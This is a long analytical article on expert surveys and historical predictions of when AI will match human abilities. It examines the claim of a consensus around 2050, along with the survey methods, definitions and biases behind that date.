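# The forecast that AI will do many complex human tasks by about 2050: the expert surveys behind it and their record

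## What the 2050 claim says and which tasks it covers

AI forecasters estimate when machines will be able to do what so far only people can do, often by asking specialists for dates. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) identified 19 surveys, the earliest published in 1972, in which respondents estimated when machines would match people across the board. Most of the groups' combined estimates fell between 2035 and 2050. From 2016 the estimates moved later, mostly to between 2040 and 2070.

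A popular claim based on these dates is that experts agree AI will do many complex human tasks by about 2050, except those that need the kind of thinking a brain's chemistry makes possible. The claim has four parts that can be checked separately: experts agree, the date is about 2050, the date applies to "many complex" tasks, and it does not apply to tasks that need biochemical thinking. The date is the best supported of the four, while the main questionnaires provide no support for the biochemical exclusion.

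The part about complex tasks probably owes something to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which Katja Grace and colleagues reported the answers of 352 machine-learning researchers. Taken together, the respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a bestselling book by 2049 and to work as a surgeon by 2053. The press left out the probability when it reported these dates. The World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017) described them as the years in which AI was "slated to take over" the tasks. MIT Technology Review's *experts predict when artificial intelligence will exceed human performance* reported that AI would not be capable of surgery until 2053.

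### Even-chance years, medians and quartiles

Forecasters usually answer with an even-chance year, the year by which they give an event a 50% probability. Suppose five experts answer 2030, 2040, 2050, 2090 and "never". The median, or middle answer, is 2050, even though one expert thinks the event will never happen and the other four dates span 60 years. The median would also have been 2050 if the experts had answered 2049, 2050, 2050, 2050 and 2051, so it doesn't show how much they disagree.

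So a median gives the middle of a group's answers but doesn't show how much the group agrees. The quartiles, the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list, do show this. In the first example they are 2040 and 2090, and they can be just as far apart in real surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

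A single year also doesn't show how uncertain an expert is. Someone who answers 2030 thinks the event is as likely as not by then, but may also think it quite possible that it won't have happened by 2060. To capture this uncertainty, AI Impacts, the research group behind the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), collects more than one year from each person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the method for the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve, to each person's three points and then averaged everyone's curves. The group's even-chance year is where the averaged curve, called the aggregate forecast, crosses 50%.

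The year in which the group's curve reaches 50% need not be the median of the experts' answers. If the five invented experts put the chance by 2050 at 90%, 70%, 50%, 20% and 0%, the average is 46%, so the group's curve reaches 50% some time after 2050 even though the middle expert said 2050. The expert who answered "never" raises another problem. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent respondents who believe the event might never happen, and Zhang and colleagues concede that there may be some. One remedy is a conditional forecast, in which respondents first say how likely the event is to happen at all and then estimate when, assuming it does.

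The answers also depend on how the question is phrased. Half of the ESPAI respondents get fixed-probability questions (by what year is it 50% likely?) and the other half get fixed-year questions (how likely is it within 20 years?). Logically, both should produce the same forecast. In 2023, the date by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 17 years away in the fixed-probability answers and 34 years away in the fixed-year answers. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally because they did not know which was more accurate.

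A single year is a poor summary of these forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points on the curve instead. In its example, automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and probably (80%) will be by 2103. That 55-year range is much closer to what the respondents believed than "2050" is.

In November 2022, Max Roser reviewed three surveys covering 812 AI experts in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* and wrote that "there is no consensus". A few respondents thought human-level AI would never exist, while others thought it probable within a few years. But 90% of the experts in the 2022 survey gave a date within the next hundred years by which they thought it had an even chance of existing. Researchers seem to know that they differ. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them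 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, and 46% answered "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute told Computerworld it was "indubitable" that by 2050 a parcel would reach the door of a lakeside cabin without any human having packed, driven or flown it. This is one person's certainty about deliveries, which differs from a group giving even odds that AI will do all human work by 2050.

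### Which event the date belongs to

The claim is that AI will do the tasks by 2050, but most of the surveys concern feasibility, meaning that a machine could be built to do a task, even if nobody uses it. AI Impacts instructs its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and it counts a single task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. A robot surgeon could therefore count as feasible even if no hospital were willing to license it. Other researchers have asked about use. In 2023, participants in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *thoughts on artificial general intelligence* judged whether such AI would be designed, tested and put into wide use around the world by 2040, so they also had to consider manufacturing, regulation and demand. Dates for feasibility and dates for wide use should therefore be listed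 separately.

The surveys use three thresholds for AI capability, two of which share a name. In ESPAI, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) uses an earlier, weaker definition from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which HLMI means machines that do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. ESPAI respondents have consistently dated FAOL more than sixty years later than the strong form of HLMI, even though the two might be expected to arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

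Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined of the three. It means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, and everyone who runs a survey has to decide how wide the range is and how well the AI must perform. The most exact definition is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's median expert gave 2050, assuming AGI comes before 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers a different threshold, "transformative AI", which systems could meet by complementing people at some tasks without outperforming them at all.

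| Event | What machines must do | Standard to beat | What respondents set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | Nothing in the definition |
| HLMI, ESPAI | Every task, unaided | Human workers, on quality and on cost | Aspects in which being human is an intrinsic advantage |
| FAOL, ESPAI | Every occupation | Human workers, on quality and on cost | Aspects in which being human is an intrinsic advantage |
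| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 | Tasks that law or culture restricts to humans |
| AGI, LEAP | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025, at no more than five times the human cost | Physical work |

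The phrase "many complex tasks" does not appear in the table. The mid-century dates are for AI doing all work, nearly all work or most professions, and the popular claim applies them to a much lower bar. When AI Impacts asked about separate tasks in 2023, the dates were far earlier. Respondents gave more than thirty of the 39 tasks, which included folding laundry and coding a payment site from scratch, at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They put wiring a new house 17 years away. Their latest date was for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, which they put 27 years away, in 2050. Yet the same survey's date for HLMI, which is supposed to include every task, was 2047. Different people answered the two questions, and the mismatch suggests that a three-year difference between forecasts means little.

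The claim that AI will be able to do many complex tasks by 2050 is therefore more cautious than the forecast researchers made in 2023. Extending the claim to *all* tasks would bring it closer to the surveys, but would leave out that the researchers gave that outcome only about a 50% chance.

### The biochemical exclusion

The last part of the claim excludes tasks that need the kind of thinking a brain's chemistry makes possible. This could mean at least three things. On the feeling reading, the excluded tasks need feeling or bodily states, such as hunger, fear or grief. On the human-role reading, they are tasks in which being human is itself the point, so even a perfect imitation would not be an acceptable substitute. On the material reading, they need thinking that cannot take place in silicon because the ability depends on the material. The three readings exclude different tasks, as a few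 cases show.

Whether the claim covers wine tasting depends on what the taster is hired to do. An instrument with chemical sensors might name the grape and the vintage, and a program trained on reviews might predict which bottle most drinkers will prefer. Neither task requires the machine to enjoy the wine. But if the taster's job is to report the pleasure of drinking it, a machine that feels no pleasure has nothing to report, so the claim doesn't cover that job under the feeling reading.

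Comforting the bereaved divides in a similar way. Part of it is performance, such as finding the right words, remembering what the dead person was like, and being available at three in the morning. Mourners can judge how well a machine does all of that. But some of them will want comfort only from a person who can grieve too, or who will one day die, however good the machine's words are. Here the feeling reading and the human-role reading both apply. The material reading applies only if finding the right words requires a biochemical brain, which is a much stronger claim.

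Jury service is the clearest example of a task that the human-role reading excludes. Weighing testimony is a matter of handling information, and a machine might do it more consistently than twelve people. It still would not be a juror, because the law gives that role to citizens, so the exclusion does not depend on brain chemistry.

None of the readings clearly excludes enzyme design, although it seems the most biochemical of the tasks. Its subject is biochemistry, but the designer's mind need not be biochemical, because the enzyme either speeds up the reaction in the test tube or doesn't, whoever designed it. The popular claim makes it easy to confuse thinking *about* chemistry with thinking *by means of* chemistry. Machines were already strong at a related problem a decade ago. *Human Computation and Convergence* (Michelucci, 2016) describes Foldit, a game in which thousands of volunteers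 searched for the best configuration of a protein molecule, and reports that only the very best human solutions beat the machine-generated ones.

The definitions of HLMI, FAOL and AGI above contain no version of the exclusion. They all define success by performance, regardless of how the machine achieves it. AI Impacts sets aside only what the human-role reading covers, which is any aspect of a task "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as acceptance as a jury member. Zhang and colleagues also used the jury example, but their rule covers tasks that law or culture restricts to humans. That is probably narrower, since no statute reserves comforting widows for humans. LEAP instead leaves out physical work, so a surgeon's operating doesn't count, but a grief counsellor's conversation and the computer half of an enzyme designer's job do.

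When the 2016 survey came out, the researcher Georgios Yannakakis objected that most of its questions dealt with well-defined cognitive tasks, whereas parts of intelligence such as emotional intelligence "go beyond cognition" (Future Timeline, 2017). This is a reasonable criticism of the choice of milestones, but the HLMI question still includes emotional tasks because it covers every task. A respondent who thought consoling people was hard for machines should have given a later date.

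AI Impacts also asked respondents to name an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could fully take over. In 2023, the most common answers were in computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77; health practitioners had 56 and management 49. Some of this may reflect professional vanity or the preceding questions, one of which was about the job of AI researcher. But the answers give no sign that respondents regarded chemistry as the dividing line. If they had shared the popular exclusion, one would expect carers, therapists and clergy at the top.

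### Whether ability depends on the brain's material

The material reading is worth considering, although no questionnaire included it. A wiring diagram leaves out much of the brain. Michelucci points to evidence that cells other than neurons take part in the brain's signalling, and notes that the biochemistry governing its activity is poorly understood. A copy of the connections alone may therefore fail to reproduce thought. *Tracing a new path in the field of AI and robotics* (Gentili and Stano, 2023) adds that single proteins process information. A molecule that binds at one site can speed up or slow down what the protein does at another, which gives a cell's signalling network some of the nonlinearity of a neural one. If this chemistry contributes to thinking, a machine without it may lack some of the ability.

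The reply is that intelligence comes down to information and computation, whatever the material, and that no known physical law restricts it to living tissue. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the prevailing view among AI scientists. Gentili and Stano themselves separate what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the mechanism that carries out the procedure. Under that scheme, proteins are part of the mechanism, and another mechanism might do the same job. Michelucci's point is an argument against copying the brain, but a machine can also reach the same result in a different way. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR credited Anthropic's Mythos model, which does not simulate brain chemistry, with an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

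The reply is the stronger argument for any task judged by its result. It does not address the feeling reading, since a machine might perform perfectly and feel nothing. Material could also still matter because of cost. Korteling and colleagues estimate that the brain is millions of times more energy-efficient than computers. ESPAI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers, while LEAP allows them to cost at most five times as much as humans. A silicon system that could do everything a person does, but whose electricity cost as much as a village's, would refute the material reading and still fail both cost requirements.

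## Early predictions and what later analysis found in them

Long before anyone polled experts, AI researchers predicted dates for human-level machines in talks and essays, usually without giving a probability. Two predictions by founders of the field have become the standard examples of its early optimism. Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

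### What Simon and Minsky predicted

*Timeline of AI timelines*, like most retellings, dates Simon's prediction to 1965, which puts his deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many early predictions to their original texts and dates this one to 1960. The 1965 date probably comes from a reprint.

Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do, and he did not expect human work to disappear within twenty years. In the same passage, he argued that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. But the prediction would have been correct only if machines could do every job by 1985, including those Simon expected people to keep, and no such machines existed then at any price.

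Minsky's prediction is vaguer. A generation might be 25 or 30 years, so his deadline fell in the 1990s. He allowed that a few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and he did not mention physical work, so his prediction was closer to LEAP's AGI than to full automation of labor. Programs of the 1990s fell far short of it; none could reliably answer ordinary questions about a newspaper story. People also quote a bolder prediction, attributed to Minsky in a 1970 *Life* magazine article, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but he denied having said it. Muehlhauser found enough errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", to make the denial credible.

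Both men seem to have extrapolated from programs that worked on small problems. Many early researchers believed that chess contained the essence of human thought, so a program that mastered it would be close to general intelligence. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess.

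Early programs also relied heavily on search, trying possible steps and then the steps that could follow. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are some 810,000 ways to play the next four turns of a chess game, and each further turn multiplies that number by about 30. Because of this growth, methods that worked on toy problems often failed on realistic ones. Muehlhauser cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974, but that "the problems were looking more difficult" by the time he joined it a few years later.

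Licklider and Good were less confident than Simon. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider expected people and computers to think together for perhaps 15 years before machines could do much alone, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that a useful artificial brain would be built within a century. If it was, he guessed it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, so his conditional forecast centred on 1979. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at all intellectual work, in about 1994. His estimated wait had grown from 20 years to 24, though the second forecast was for a more capable machine.

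### Two polls with longer horizons

A 1972 poll suggests that many computer scientists expected a much longer wait than Simon did. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results in 1973. In the poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years computers would take to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The options were 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years.

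*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the results as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Muehlhauser's figures, from another publication of the same poll, show similar proportions: 27% of respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later.

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that most later surveys gave medians of only 30 to 40 years. She also notes that a respondent who thought 35 years likely may have rounded up to 50. If the actual estimates of those who chose 50 years were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 40 years, still twice Simon's estimate.

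Computers had not reached the level of an adult human in every area by 2022, so the largest group of respondents, who said it would take more than 50 years, was right. This is only modest evidence of skill, because "more than 50 years" covers any date from 2023 onward. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

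In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field. According to Moor's *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006), one aim was to project where AI was going. Participants used wireless voting devices to pick the earliest time at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom obtained the results from the organisers.

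| Earliest time | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Of the 123 voters, 100 put the event after 2056 or ruled it out, which is hard to reconcile with a consensus on 2050. The question also asked for the *earliest* time, and the year by which a person thought the event had an even chance of happening would normally be later.

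The voters included prominent researchers and veterans of the 1956 workshop, but AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays Muehlhauser's warning that many were probably students. He also suspected that some voters took the question to be partly about consciousness. Two other votes at the conference lend this suspicion some support. Only 21% of 89 voters thought that people would never understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate human thought, and 14% of 110 said the same about the brain's architecture. If the 41% had meant that machines can never think, those shares would probably be higher. Many of them may have believed that a machine could reproduce thought but not everything that goes with it, such as feeling.

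### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to find out what was typical by counting predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities.

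The dates came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% probability, or the median expert's date for a group. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about machines slightly below or far above human level. Other cases required judgement, because "within thirty years" might be a range with a midpoint 15 years away or might just mean thirty years.

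The predicted dates varied widely. Predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven dates fell after 2100. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The two groups' predictions were so similar that Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped. They found much the same pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI.

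Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the explanation.

Research on expert judgement had led Armstrong and Sotala to expect poor forecasts. Experts tend to do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Human-level AI would be a unique event, and someone who predicts it may wait decades for the answer. Prediction is also harder if AI needs new ideas rather than mostly steady work. Studios can roughly predict when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann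 hypothesis, a conjecture that has been open since the 19th century. Dates based on the growth of computing power, such as those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, have this weakness unless faster computers are enough by themselves to produce human-level AI.

### What the re-examination changed

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert, but had one for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority". Exactly 62 entries were labeled that way. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread the label, and they agreed with her. It covered experts who gave no reasons for their dates and non-experts who relied on experts, while experts who offered a model or an argument were in the other group. Several people, including Good,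 Kurzweil and Moravec, were in both groups.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the predictor's actual field:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they no longer look alike. People who worked on AGI gave the earliest dates. They may have known more, but they had also presumably chosen the work because they thought AGI was achievable, and the table cannot show which explains their dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) had meanwhile repeated the view that expert judgement on AI dates is unreliable. The dates are still widely scattered, so the correction doesn't refute this view, but it does remove the claim that experts and amateurs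 are indistinguishable.

AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years. It then added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. It also coded the dates differently, recording the first year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median on this measure was 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method. Among statements made since 2000, the median was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. The median public prediction among AI researchers outside AGI was thus already close to 2050, though the sample was very small.

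AI Impacts agreed with Armstrong and Sotala about lifetimes, finding almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017). It was more sceptical about the collection of predictions, because people may volunteer a prediction when they have something exciting to announce, and surveys of comparable people produced dates roughly a decade later. The entries are also not independent of one another. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

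AI Impacts also disputed what the 15 failed predictions meant. Armstrong and Sotala had reasoned that newer predictions probably shared the flaws of the failed ones because the two sets looked alike. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains the problem with a hypothetical case, roughly as follows. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the ten-year predictions have failed, but only two thirds of the twenty-year ones and one third of the thirty-year ones. Short predictions are overrepresented among the failures even though people made the same mix of predictions each time. So if the failures have the same spread as the whole collection, the mix must have changed over time.

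AI Impacts directly compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that both groups put AI a similar number of years away. If the older predictions were based on bad methods, this similarity is some evidence against the newer ones.

### Platt's law as a test

Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the rule of thumb that people always predict human-level AI about thirty years from the time of the forecast.

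This description is only partly right. In AI Impacts' version of the collection, the median prediction was 30 years ahead, and the distance correlated only weakly with the year of the prediction (0.13), although most of the predictions came from only a decade or two. But the six statements from before 1980 all gave less than 30 years. If early predictors had been as likely as later ones to go above the median, the chance of all six falling below it would have been one in 64. The polls of 1972 and 2006 gave longer medians, of about 50 years and more than 50 years.

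The law is more useful as a test of forecasts. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI could answer "thirty years" whenever anyone asks, giving 2020 as the date in 1990 and 2050 in 2020. A well-informed forecaster might also have said 2050 in 2020, so a 2050 date given around 2020 cannot show by itself that the forecaster knows anything about when AI will arrive.

A forecaster whose predicted date keeps receding is not necessarily careless, either. AI Impacts observes that some reasonable beliefs about AI's arrival look the same after time has passed. Suppose someone thinks the decisive discovery has a 2.3% chance of happening in any given year, however long people have already waited. The chance of going 30 years without it is 0.977^30, or about 50%. In 1990, this person would put the even-chance year at 2020, and if the discovery still hadn't come by then, they would move it to 2050. Their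 forecasts would follow Platt's law exactly without any error of logic. But their belief implies that no research result between 1990 and 2020 brought the discovery any closer, which would need some defending.

To judge whether a forecast reflects knowledge or habit, we need to look at the forecaster's reasons and at predictions that come due sooner, such as the dates researchers gave in 2016 and 2022 for individual AI milestones. A forecast can differ slightly from the usual number of years and still reflect habit. In 2026, LEAP's median expert gave 2050, which was 24 years away. That is less than the 30 years of Platt's law, but within the 16-to-25-year range that predictors already favoured in Armstrong and Sotala's collection.

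## The polls of 2009 to 2013 that put the even chance near 2050

Three polls from 2009 to 2013 popularized the mid-century date. Two surveyed a few dozen people at specialist conferences. The third, by Müller and Bostrom, drew 170 responses from four groups, and books and newspapers went on to quote it.

### Two small conference polls

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at AGI-09, a Washington conference for researchers working directly towards artificial general intelligence. Seventeen said they were doing AI research. Eleven worked at universities, six of them as PhD students.

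*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey that asked participants when AI would reach four milestones: passing a third-grade school exam (for children of about nine), passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing human intelligence. Participants gave a best-guess year for each milestone and further years for other levels of confidence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* treats the best guess as the even-chance year. The median best guesses were 2030 for the school exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-level science. For the Turing test, the median years were 2020 for 10% confidence and 2075 for 90% confidence.

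The forecast for passing the Turing test comes closest to a date for human-level AI, but the milestone was ambiguous. Some participants asked which version of the test the organisers meant. They were told to imagine an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might fool a judge for five minutes.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that the experts also disagreed strongly about the timing and order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-level science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that clever would have to hide its superiority to pass as a person. Another suggested that "advances in natural language processing" might let a machine pass the school exam without being as intelligent as a child. Chatbots now answer primary-school exam questions easily, several years before 2030, and they can do so because of advances in language processing.

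In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute held its Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford for philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports on the 35 questionnaires returned, a response rate of about 41%. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about a machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is a high standard, though it leaves out physical work. Respondents had to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

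The median date for a 50% chance was 2050. A quarter of those dates were 2040 or earlier, and a quarter were 2080 or later, with the latest at 3050. The median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were 2028 and 2150. Two responses implied that such a machine was impossible, and three more implied that the chance it would ever exist was between 50% and 90%.

One item in the questionnaire, due to be settled within a month, asked whether IBM's Watson computer would beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. The median probability was 64.5%, and Watson won. One correct forecast at those odds is very little evidence of the group's skill. Respondents were also asked how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by it, and 12 expected a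 completely artificial one, related to the brain as planes are to birds.

Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and warned that the attendees had selected themselves and that some had come in groups that presumably shared views. Müller and Bostrom reported that this audience also overlapped significantly with the one at AGI-09. The two polls are therefore not fully independent measures of expert opinion.

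### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Müller and Bostrom wanted more respondents and a question that others could repeat. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they approached four groups, which they labelled PT-AI, AGI, EETN and TOP100.

The PT-AI group was the 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists rather than engineers, and many doubted claims of easy progress. The AGI group was the 111 people who attended two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom hosted in Oxford in December 2012. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. Müller and Bostrom could not get its members' addresses, so they wrote to its mailing list of about 250 people. For TOP100, they took the hundred most-cited living authors in AI from Microsoft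 Academic Search and looked up their email addresses.

People who did not answer received two reminders. Anyone in more than one group received a single questionnaire, but their answer counted in each group, so the 170 responses may have come from slightly fewer people. Of the respondents, 107 gave computer science as their home discipline, 20 philosophy, and 14 psychology or cognitive science.

The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Before giving any dates, respondents ticked the research approaches they thought would contribute most, partly to make them think about what HLMI involves. They had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which presumably excludes events such as a world war. For each of three probabilities, they chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked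 "never". The table gives the median, with the mean in brackets.

| Group | Replies / invited | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 / 88 (49%) | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 72 / 111 (65%) | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 26 / 250 (10%) | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 29 / 100 (29%) | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
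| All | 170 / 549 (31%) | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

Müller and Bostrom summed up the result as an even chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The ten-year range reflects the make-up of the sample. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and its median was 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. Without the AGI group, the overall median would have been between 2048 and 2050, because a pooled median can't fall outside the range of the group medians.

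The means are much later than the medians because an answer could be only a few years earlier than the rest but thousands of years later. The standard deviation for the even-chance year was 153 years. The median is a better guide to the typical answer here, but the gap between the mean and the median reflects the respondents who expected a very long wait.

Neither figure includes the people who ticked "never". Only 7 did so for the 50% level, too few to matter much, but 28 did for the 90% level. The 2075 date is therefore the median among about 142 people who named a year. Counting the 28 as later than any date would have moved the median from about the 71st of those dates to the 86th, probably past 2075.

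The first of the dates, 2022, passed without HLMI, as respondents who gave it a 10% chance would have expected. The list of research approaches has held up only in part. Cognitive science came top with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, with 40%. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, but nobody did in TOP100, the group of most-cited researchers.

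### What "most professions" requires

This definition is the closest of those used in surveys to the popular claim about "many complex human tasks". A machine that was very bad at surgery, plumbing and childcare would still count as HLMI if it could do most other professions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* used a stricter definition, which a machine would fail if people still did even one task better or more cheaply. Under that definition, the even-chance year was around 2060.

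Müller and Bostrom conceded that they could have explained what they meant by "most" professions. It could mean more than half of the professions on a list, or the professions in which most people work. A long list would include many specialised desk jobs that employ few people, while a few large occupations, such as farming, driving and shop work, employ a great many and require physical as well as mental work. A respondent who counted job titles might reasonably have given an earlier date than one who counted workers.

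The phrase "typical human" is also unclear, and one expert wrote back to complain that he could not say what a typical human was. A typical human cannot perform surgery, so a machine that cannot perform it either would count as matching one. Respondents presumably took the phrase to mean a typical surgeon, but that isn't in the definition.

Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, proposed a more exact definition of HLMI than Müller and Bostrom's. The machine would have to perform at least as well as the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human cost. A machine doing a job that pays $20 an hour could cost $200,000 an hour and still qualify. Müller and Bostrom left many of these choices to the respondent. They set no limit on cost, for example,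 so two people who gave the same year may have had quite different machines in mind.

Muehlhauser also observed that AI will not reach human level in every occupation at once. By the time it matches people in the last profession, it will probably be far better than them at many of the others. AI could therefore reach human level in "most professions" long before it can do "every task", so a forecaster can consistently give 2050 for the first and a much later year for the second.

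### Whether the respondents were typical

Optimism may draw people to AGI conferences as well as into AGI research. Someone who thought AGI was two centuries away would have had little reason to travel to the Oxford conference. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives this as a reason to expect dates that are too early, even if every attendee is well informed.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. Among the collected public predictions made since 2000, the medians of AGI researchers and other AI researchers were 18 years apart, but AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic. The gap was smaller in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the AGI group's median even-chance year was ten years earlier than that of TOP100, the most-cited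 researchers, and the means were almost identical, at 2073 and 2072. The sceptical theorists of PT-AI gave a median of 2048, close to that of TOP100.

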